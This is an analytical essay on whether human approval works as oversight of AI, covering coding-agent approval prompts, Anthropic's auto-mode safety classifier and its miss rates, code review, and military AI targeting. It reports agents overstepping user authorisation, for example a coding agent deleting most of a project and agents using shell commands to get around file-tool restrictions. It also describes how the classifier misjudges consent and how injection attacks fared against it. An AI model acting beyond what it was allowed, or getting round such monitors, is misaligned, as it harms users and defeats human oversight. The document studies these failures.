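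The findings on repetition should apply more directly to AI approvals, since they concern how people treat a signal that seldom matters. The finding that nurses responded much faster to alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms than to other alarms should also apply more directly. It suggests that people can ignore most signals and still notice a serious one, if it looks or sounds different and they have learned that it usually matters. An approval request for a dangerous command seldom meets either condition when it looks like hundreds of requests for harmless ones.

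Reviewers also get fewer second chances than clinicians do. Some alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms keep sounding until a clinician silences them, so a nurse who misses the first few beeps can still respond. An approval prompt disappears when the programmer clicks yes, and the command may already have run before they reconsider.

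## Usage records from AI coding agents

Programmers who tire of approval prompts can usually turn them off with one setting, and the company that makes the agent can count how many do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Nearly all of these users had made the rule very broad. About 5% of active users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost as much. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% of users had at some point bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts bypassed.

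The 97% approval rate leaves out many of the actions of the most permissive users, because commands covered by a standing rule and actions in a bypassed session produce no prompt. Anthropic reported a rate of 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. If both figures count the same thing, the share of prompts that users refuse fell by more than half, from 7% to 3%. But Anthropic doesn't say whether they do, and an agent that made fewer bad requests would produce the same change.

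Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, a much higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is probably right, since users are unlikely to reject so many plans without reading them. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan. A plan can be safe and still describe a feature the user doesn't want, whereas most commands are routine steps in work the user has already asked for. The figure shows that programmers will read and refuse a proposal about the direction of the work, but not how many dangerous plans they would catch.

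### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping.

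The rise in automatic approval could mean that experienced users have stopped checking. Anthropic favors the interpretation that they now watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action. A user who is asked to approve every step has little need to interrupt, because refusing the next request has much the same effect.

The extra interruptions are evidence that experienced users still monitor the agent, but most seem to concern the quality of its work. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but stopping a dangerous action does not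 appear as a separate common reason. Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate shows how many dangerous actions people stopped.

Watching an agent prevents harm only if the person can act in time, and a delete command may finish in less than a second. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, so the programmer is often still at the screen when the agent stops. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, and few people will watch closely for that long. One graduate student interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked in the background.

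Experience may not cause either trend. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared the following February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

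People seem to pay less attention to difficult work by other companies' agents too. Anthropic examined actions by agents its customers had built on its models, and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Both are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people stop doing it first on long tasks, where an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

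### What developers say about the prompts

A programmer who trusts the agent and one who has a deadline look the same in the logs. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one programmer who had almost stopped reviewing code when under pressure. With three hours to deliver something, the programmer would let the agent generate the code, and would then test that it worked and ship it: "I'm not going to read anything." Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after noticing that the agent kept asking for similar things.

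Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they skim them. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. Some of this carelessness is deliberate. One participant interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* knowingly skipped checks on low-priority work and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

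In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of developers said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. That would be a good policy if people followed it, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool that learns from past answers shouldn't assume that a user who has clicked "allow" 50 times wants the same answer given automatically from then on, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry.

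Users who save their attention for risky requests must also be able to recognise them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. Codex asked the user to approve a line of script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched it for the new word. One of the possible answers would stop Codex from ever asking about that editing command again. A user in a hurry who chose that answer would have approved later edits to other files without seeing them.

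Missing or poorly informed user review played a part in 105 of the study's 290 public reports. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and include 158 cases of confirmed harm, while the rest are demonstrated attacks and weaknesses. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where it was known whether the user could recover the files. One person turned off delete protection in Cursor, another coding agent, so that it could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

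These reports don't show how much automatic approval adds to the risk. It was a factor in 28% of them, and 25% of Claude Code sessions begin with prompts bypassed, so a crude comparison suggests that such sessions go wrong about as often as others. But the reports cover 13 different agents, and users who had switched off the prompts might be embarrassed to report the result. Approval was also only one of several defences that failed. Failures of the agents' built-in guardrails were a factor in 147 reports. In 77, the agent could get around a restriction on its file tools by using a shell command.

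### Review of finished changes on GitHub

An agent's work often goes through another approval step when someone proposes adding it to a shared project. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, this proposal is called a pull request, and project members can review it before merging it. Records of these pull requests partly contradict the trend in Claude Code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, close to the rate for human-written ones. Projects seem to have tried merging agents' work without review and then decided against it.

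Even so, they merged agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones and discussed them less. Agarwal and colleagues cite figures showing that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

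Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient with agent-written code as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during 2025. Between the first and second half of their reviews, the share they approved rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same dataset, found that the rise persisted after controls for the date and for the size of the change. Neither control rules out the possibility that reviewers approved more because the agents' code had improved.

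Both findings can be true, because a project can require review of every change while its reviewers look less closely as their backlog grows. *Habituation at the Gate* found that the median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Reviewers were also commenting less, so the increase fits a growing backlog better than slower reading.

More recent data suggest that attention to human-written code is falling as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects for AI research up to the middle of 2026. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of change over time, and the rate for changes without traces of AI fell to about that for AI-written ones. The share of merged changes with a formal review by someone other than the author also declined, though less among projects that were active throughout,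 where the median was 40%. By the end, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. Programmers may have used AI in many others without leaving traces, which would help explain why comments on apparently human work also declined.

Less discussion does not necessarily mean worse software. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number of human-written ones from popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones or slightly less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that agents' merged code is not generally worse, but weaker evidence that review could be dropped, because every change in the sample had been accepted into a project and agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined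 tasks. The study may also have missed some bugs, since bugs take time to surface and the data end in November 2025.

### The check that replaced the prompt

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier decides most of the approval requests that Claude Code used to send to the user.

In the original design, as Anthropic describes it, the agent can read and search files without a check by the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to the classifier, which is a second Claude model. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It checks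 whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task.

The classifier has more than 20 default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security (such as by switching off logging or changing the agent's own permissions), running code from untrusted sources, skipping review, and disturbing other people's work. Under these rules, a user's request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

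A blocked agent is told why and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the session if no user is present. Three mistaken blocks in a row would be very unlikely by chance, so when Claude Code goes back to the user, it is often because the agent keeps attempting something the classifier doesn't allow.

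The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Anthropic lets organisations add other actions to this group. A user who still wants one of these actions carried out must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Like human review, the classifier involves a trade-off between missed dangers and interruptions. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. Its second stage reasons at more length about anything the first has flagged. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions that overstepped what the user wanted. With the second stage added, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the real overstepping actions.

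If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the first stage alone would stop about nine of the ten dangerous ones and about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Anthropic has in effect accepted that one more dangerous action will get through in exchange for about 800 fewer interruptions. Most users would probably make the same choice, but it is about convenience as well as safety.

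The share of dangerous actions that the classifier misses depends on the test.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in employees' real sessions that overstepped the request | 52 | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the testers' sessions | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

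The test on real sessions is the most relevant but by far the smallest. It has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Each action was one that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so people had caught some of them, possibly including some that the classifier missed. The results in the first two rows come from an earlier version of the classifier. Anthropic has since given it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

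### Results in everyday use

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The harm scale ran from 0, for something easily reversed, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

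These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. If they had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. The systems could flag auto mode sessions more often because an attempt that the classifier blocks might still look suspicious enough to flag.

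Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to review changes to high-stakes systems themselves, so those who followed its advice would have had more chances to damage something important while in manual mode. Half of command-line users also had standing rules, so "manual" sessions may have included many commands that nobody approved individually. Both factors could make the classifier look better by comparison. The comparison is still fair as a test against what programmers actually do, but it doesn't show how the classifier compares with manual approval when people read the prompts.

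The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Anthropic does not report the number of sessions or any check of the model's grades against human grades. A direct test would randomly assign similar users to each mode and count harm across all their sessions. Without such a test, the figures are moderate evidence that auto mode does no worse than manual approval, and weaker evidence that it more than halves serious harm.

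Anthropic also advertises that, among Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. Early adopters may be the most productive people anyway, and a pull request can be large or trivial. If the gain is real, it creates more work at the next approval step. A team with 25% more pull requests and no extra review time must spend a fifth less time on each one. The company Nuro runs agents in auto mode overnight and has people review the finished pull requests in the morning.

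It is hard to judge the classifier from its block rate. At the company Gusto, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. Every block at Gusto could in principle have been a mistake, and someone would have to examine a sample of them to find out.

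On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. In August, Anthropic had planned to change the default for Enterprise customers within about a month.

OpenAI's Codex offers a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 hidden-instruction attacks, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a classifier, so almost all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a larger difference, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded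 against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. The tests used versions from July, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

Other makers reduce approval prompts in simpler ways. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode let the agent edit project files without asking. Codex and Cursor also run shell commands in a sandbox by default, which limits the files the commands can reach. If a command fails there, the agent may ask to run it outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox entirely.

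### Should software replace the approver?

In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register that having a human in the loop is not the gold standard companies believe it is. According to a summary of his argument by the technology news site The Next Web, people lose concentration when they make the same decision repeatedly, and they come to accept deviations that once would have worried them. The catch rate among Anthropic's testers supports his argument.

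The case for replacement is strongest for programmers who have already stopped reviewing. In a bypassed session, nobody checks anything, so a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Auto mode also sets aside the broadest standing rules, which puts some commands that had been running unchecked back under review. Anthropic originally presented auto mode in these terms, and conceded that the switch is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

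The change of default doesn't affect those two groups as this argument would suggest. Users who have never changed their settings move from manual approval to auto mode, but those who have made bypass their default stay on it. Anthropic says only that bypass users may see a one-time invitation to switch. The people with most to gain from the classifier therefore have to choose it, while new users get it whether or not they would have read their prompts.

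Saving attention also makes sense because few actions do lasting damage. In the February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, two or three of an agent's 300 actions would be irreversible, and a person asked about all 300 would spend nearly all their effort on actions that can be undone. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should ask whether people are in a position to intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the figures on standing rules suggest that many users would evade such a requirement.

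Amazon still relies on people for larger decisions. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that changes by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused outages in part of Amazon's cloud service after engineers had let it work with minimal oversight. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a series of incidents in which Amazon lost orders and revenue, after which it required senior engineers to do additional reviews of AI-assisted changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer caused it by following inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page.

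AWS likewise recommends on its security blog that a person approve pull requests before agents' code reaches live systems. This is consistent with Brandwine's argument, which concerns routine approvals. A senior engineer who reviews a few important changes a day has time to examine them, unlike a programmer who answers a prompt every few seconds.

A model that replaces the human approver may share the agent's blind spots. Anthropic's classifier and the agent it checks are both Claude models. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might accept "clean up the PR" as permission for a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The agent presumably understood the request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from persuading it, but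 two similar models can still misread the same sentence independently. The user, who knows what the sentence meant, would have been a better check, provided they read the approval prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how often the agent and the classifier misjudge the same action.

AI reviewers of finished code have a mixed record too. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compared agent-written pull requests that drew comments only from AI reviewers with those that drew comments only from people. Projects merged 45% of the first group and 68% of the second, and much of the AI feedback was noise. The difference may partly reflect which pull requests people choose to review, since a change that nobody on a project wants will get comments only from AI reviewers.

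Loss of skill is a slower problem, and the evidence for it among programmers is mostly testimony. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that "my coding skills are getting rusty" from generating everything with AI. In the engineering blogs and online discussions that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, programmers say that hurried reviews leave them understanding the code less well, which makes the next review harder. Auto mode could make this worse because, after repeated blocks, it returns the decision to a user who must judge an unusually difficult request and may not have followed the work for hours. Users probably learned little, though, from clicking "yes" hundreds of times a day.

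It is also unclear who is responsible for an action that software approved. A manual prompt at least leaves a record of a person's consent. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier makes the decision under rules that the user or an employer may have edited. Anthropic warns that the classifier does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users therefore have to recognise which changes are high-stakes.

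Many software projects address human oversight of AI-written code when someone submits the finished change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries with experience of code review. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests on principle, but they wanted a person who could explain the change, answer questions and maintain it after it was merged. Without such a person, the reviewer has to work out what the code is for and whether anyone has tested it. The paper also cites a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories, in which 118 had a policy on AI and about three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. A programmer who submits an agent's overnight work to one of these projects may therefore have to vouch for the result without having approved any of the steps that produced it.

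## Military tempo and the approval of AI-suggested targets

Soldiers hurry because an enemy is making decisions too and a slow answer can get people killed, whereas programmers who hurry through an agent's requests mostly want to save their own time. A hasty answer can also get people killed, and nobody can undo a strike the way a programmer can restore a deleted file.

### Why armed forces value tempo

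John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot, gave the best-known account of why tempo matters in briefings he developed from the 1970s onwards. In his account, each side in a fight repeatedly observes what is happening, orients itself by fitting the new information to what it already knows, decides, and acts. If one side completes this cycle in 10 minutes and the other in 30, then by the time the slower side acts, its information is half an hour old and the faster side has moved two or three times. If this continues, the slower side's decisions fit the situation less and less, and its units may stop working together.

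Boyd regarded orientation as the most important step because it shapes the other three. Deciding faster does not help a commander who has misread the situation.

*Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic manual (1989, revised 1997), defines tempo as speed over time and stresses that only speed relative to the enemy matters. It says that because no battlefield problem has a perfect solution, commanders should choose a promising course of action with acceptable risk, and do so faster than their opponent. But it also says that units can't keep up a high speed indefinitely, so they alternate between fast and slow, and that commanders should not rush decisions when time is not the limiting factor, as in planning ahead.

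This exception covers much of what targeting software now does. US doctrine distinguishes dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during the fighting, from deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners chose in advance. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but a headquarters building will usually still be there tomorrow. If planners want to hit hundreds of buildings at once, before the enemy can disperse, they set the deadline themselves and can start checking the list weeks earlier.

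The Pentagon now calls its aim "decision advantage", the ability to understand a situation and decide on it better and faster than a rival. The phrase appears in the title of its 2023 strategy for data and AI. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a March 2026 memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg called for investment in AI to maintain that advantage. Two days after the memo, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said that AI tools helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A headquarters can measure how fast it made its decisions on the same day, but it may need an investigation lasting months to find out whether they were smarter.

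### What US policy requires of human judgment

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an approval step. US officials have said at United Nations talks that the appropriate level depends on the weapon, the mission and the setting.

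Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most new autonomous weapons need an extra review by senior officials, but semi-autonomous ones do not. The distinction depends on who selects the target, not on how carefully they do it, so an operator who accepts the software's suggestion after five seconds still counts as having selected it.

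Software that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so it fits awkwardly into the Pentagon's AI policy. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee proposed a change in its defence bill for the coming year. According to Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), the change would extend the policy to software that helps to develop targets or recommend attacks, or that materially affects either. Hudson welcomes the change but wants a stricter rule. After credible evidence of grave harm to civilians, his rule would require the military to suspend the system in comparable missions, let outsiders examine the data and approvals, and explain publicly what part the system played.

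A supplier's contract can also limit what the military does with AI. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of its Claude models and drop restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The terms Anthropic defended would not have specified how long a person must look at a target before approving it.

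On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

International law comes closer to regulating the review itself, because it requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. What is feasible depends partly on the time available. A crew under missile attack can do far less checking than planners who have weeks.

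### From detection to strike order

The Maven Smart System is a software platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. The platform now combines satellite and drone images, radar, intercepted communications and other information on one map. According to CSIS, Central Command's version had 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

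The Pentagon's public demonstrations and the accounts by CSIS and Klare suggest that a target passes through roughly these steps.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Puts a yellow box around a possible target in an image | Confirms or corrects the label |
| Selection | Shows the target with other intelligence, and can rank a list by importance | Chooses a target |
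| Plan of attack | Ranks aircraft and other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Chooses one |
| Strike order | Lets the user give the order on the same screen | Gives the order |
| Assessment | Shows the results, and can draw up a new target list from damage reports | Judges the effect |

A person makes a decision at every step, but the people deciding don't all check the same thing. Once an analyst has confirmed that a building is a naval facility, the officer who compares aircraft sees a confirmed naval facility. The officer may check the distance and fuel carefully without considering what the building is. Four approvals in a row can therefore include only one check of the building's identity, which is the fact that matters most.

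Before Maven, the same work took eight or nine separate systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that people were "literally moving detections left and right". Much of that effort was wasted, and copying information by hand introduces errors. But each transfer also put the target in front of someone who might have questioned it, and an organisation that removes the transfers may have to deliberately create another chance for someone to do so.

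Ranked lists also make it easier to approve targets in batches. An officer can examine each target or approve the whole list at once, and the resulting strike orders would look much the same.

Reviewers have had good reason to question the software's labels. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. If Maven's errors and the analysts' were independent, the analyst would be right in about 78% of the cases where only one of them was, so an analyst who disagreed with a label should usually have overruled it. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figures.

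### Targets per day and minutes per target

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS cites an assessment that the Iraq cell, widely considered the most efficient in US history, had more than 2,000 staff, while the 18th Airborne's cell had about 20.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) puts the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

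A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. It would be a mistake to conclude that somebody had 86 seconds to consider each one, because many people can review targets at the same time and can start before the war does. The average depends on all of these:

average review time per target = number of reviewers × time each spends reviewing / number of targets

| Reviewers | Time each spends reviewing | Average per target, for 1,000 targets |
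|---|---|---|
| 5 | One 12-hour shift | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | One 12-hour shift | 14 minutes |
| 20 | Thirty 12-hour shifts before the war | 7.2 hours |

These three rows are illustrations. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, and the published totals are consistent with any of the rows. Even a known average could hide large differences between targets. If 100 difficult targets took two hours each, an average of 14 minutes would leave less than three minutes for each of the other 900.

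Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, believes operators had too little time to review the intelligence behind a target. In a Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes him describing the window for this review as "exceedingly small". This is an expert's judgement, and Feldstein does not give a measured time.

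The military could settle the matter with its own records. For every target, a useful log would show when each reviewer opened and closed the file, which images they looked at, and when those images were taken. It would also count the targets that reviewers rejected or sent back. A planner could then see whether review times fell as the daily number of targets rose. To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a headquarters would also need to plant known errors, such as a hospital entered as a barracks, in a test list that could not reach a real weapon. None of this would reveal secret methods if an inspector with a security clearance published only the totals.

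### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016.

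A Bloomberg investigation gives the most detailed account of what went wrong, and Torpey (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg of three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven.

US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the strike's planners never saw the note.

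Three sources told CNN that senior officers also disregarded repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", as The New Arab reports in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's platform for developing targets had such alerts built in. If the sources are right, the case resembles a doctor overriding a drug alert. But a doctor often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, while a planner can't know that an old record is still accurate without checking something newer.

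The officials said that some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why. They entered the Minab site with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was current, they made an error of omission.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically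 possible before the war, but it doesn't establish that Palantir had a duty to provide one.

In March, other officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and spoke of "human error in wartime". Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive role in choosing the target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current images with older ones. Ten more minutes reviewing the same file might not have helped them.

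These accounts can be reconciled. People failed to update a record, other people reportedly overrode warnings about its age, and some users of the software assumed it would detect that the record was out of date. Haste can't explain why a note from 2019 was still missing from the database seven years later, but it can help explain why nobody discovered the problem in time. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmations, and that Maven had condensed hours of work on target lists into minutes.

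The Pentagon had also cut the staff who looked for such mistakes. Its teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each.

Much of this comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame from their own unit to a contractor, or the other way round. By 11 March, a US military inquiry had reached a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how long anyone examined the site, who gave the final approval, or whether that person saw a warning.

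In a report published in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment.

The delay also harms military operations. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that analysts completed the first two stages of a three-stage damage assessment within a week of the strike. The third, a thorough examination of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July, although sources said analysts almost always do it immediately after a noteworthy strike. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with those involved, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes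 avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the internal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that it took time because the failures went back years.

In Boyd's terms, US forces could act very quickly but were slow to observe the results. At 100 strikes a day, a week's delay in discovering that a database is out of date means 700 more strikes based on it. At the average pace of the first 12 days in Iran, the same delay means about 3,200.

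### Twenty seconds for each target

The best-known claim about the time spent reviewing each target comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of the Israeli system Lavender in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 of them as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and was merely a stamp of approval.

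The officers said they used those seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They knew the armed groups had few or no women in such roles, so a woman's voice on the phone meant a mistake. This check could catch a woman the software had marked, but not a male civilian with a militant's name or a militant's old phone. The officers said the army had examined a sample of several hundred targets and found about 10% wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked, and most of the men among them would have passed the check.

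The officer said he handled dozens of targets a day. Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, so lack of time alone can't explain such short reviews unless other duties filled the rest of his day. The officers also blamed pressure from superiors to produce more targets. They said that when targets ran low, the army lowered the rating at which a person counted as a target. Lowering it raises the share of innocent people among the targets while reviewers are under pressure to approve them.

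The Israeli army denied this account. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and military rules.

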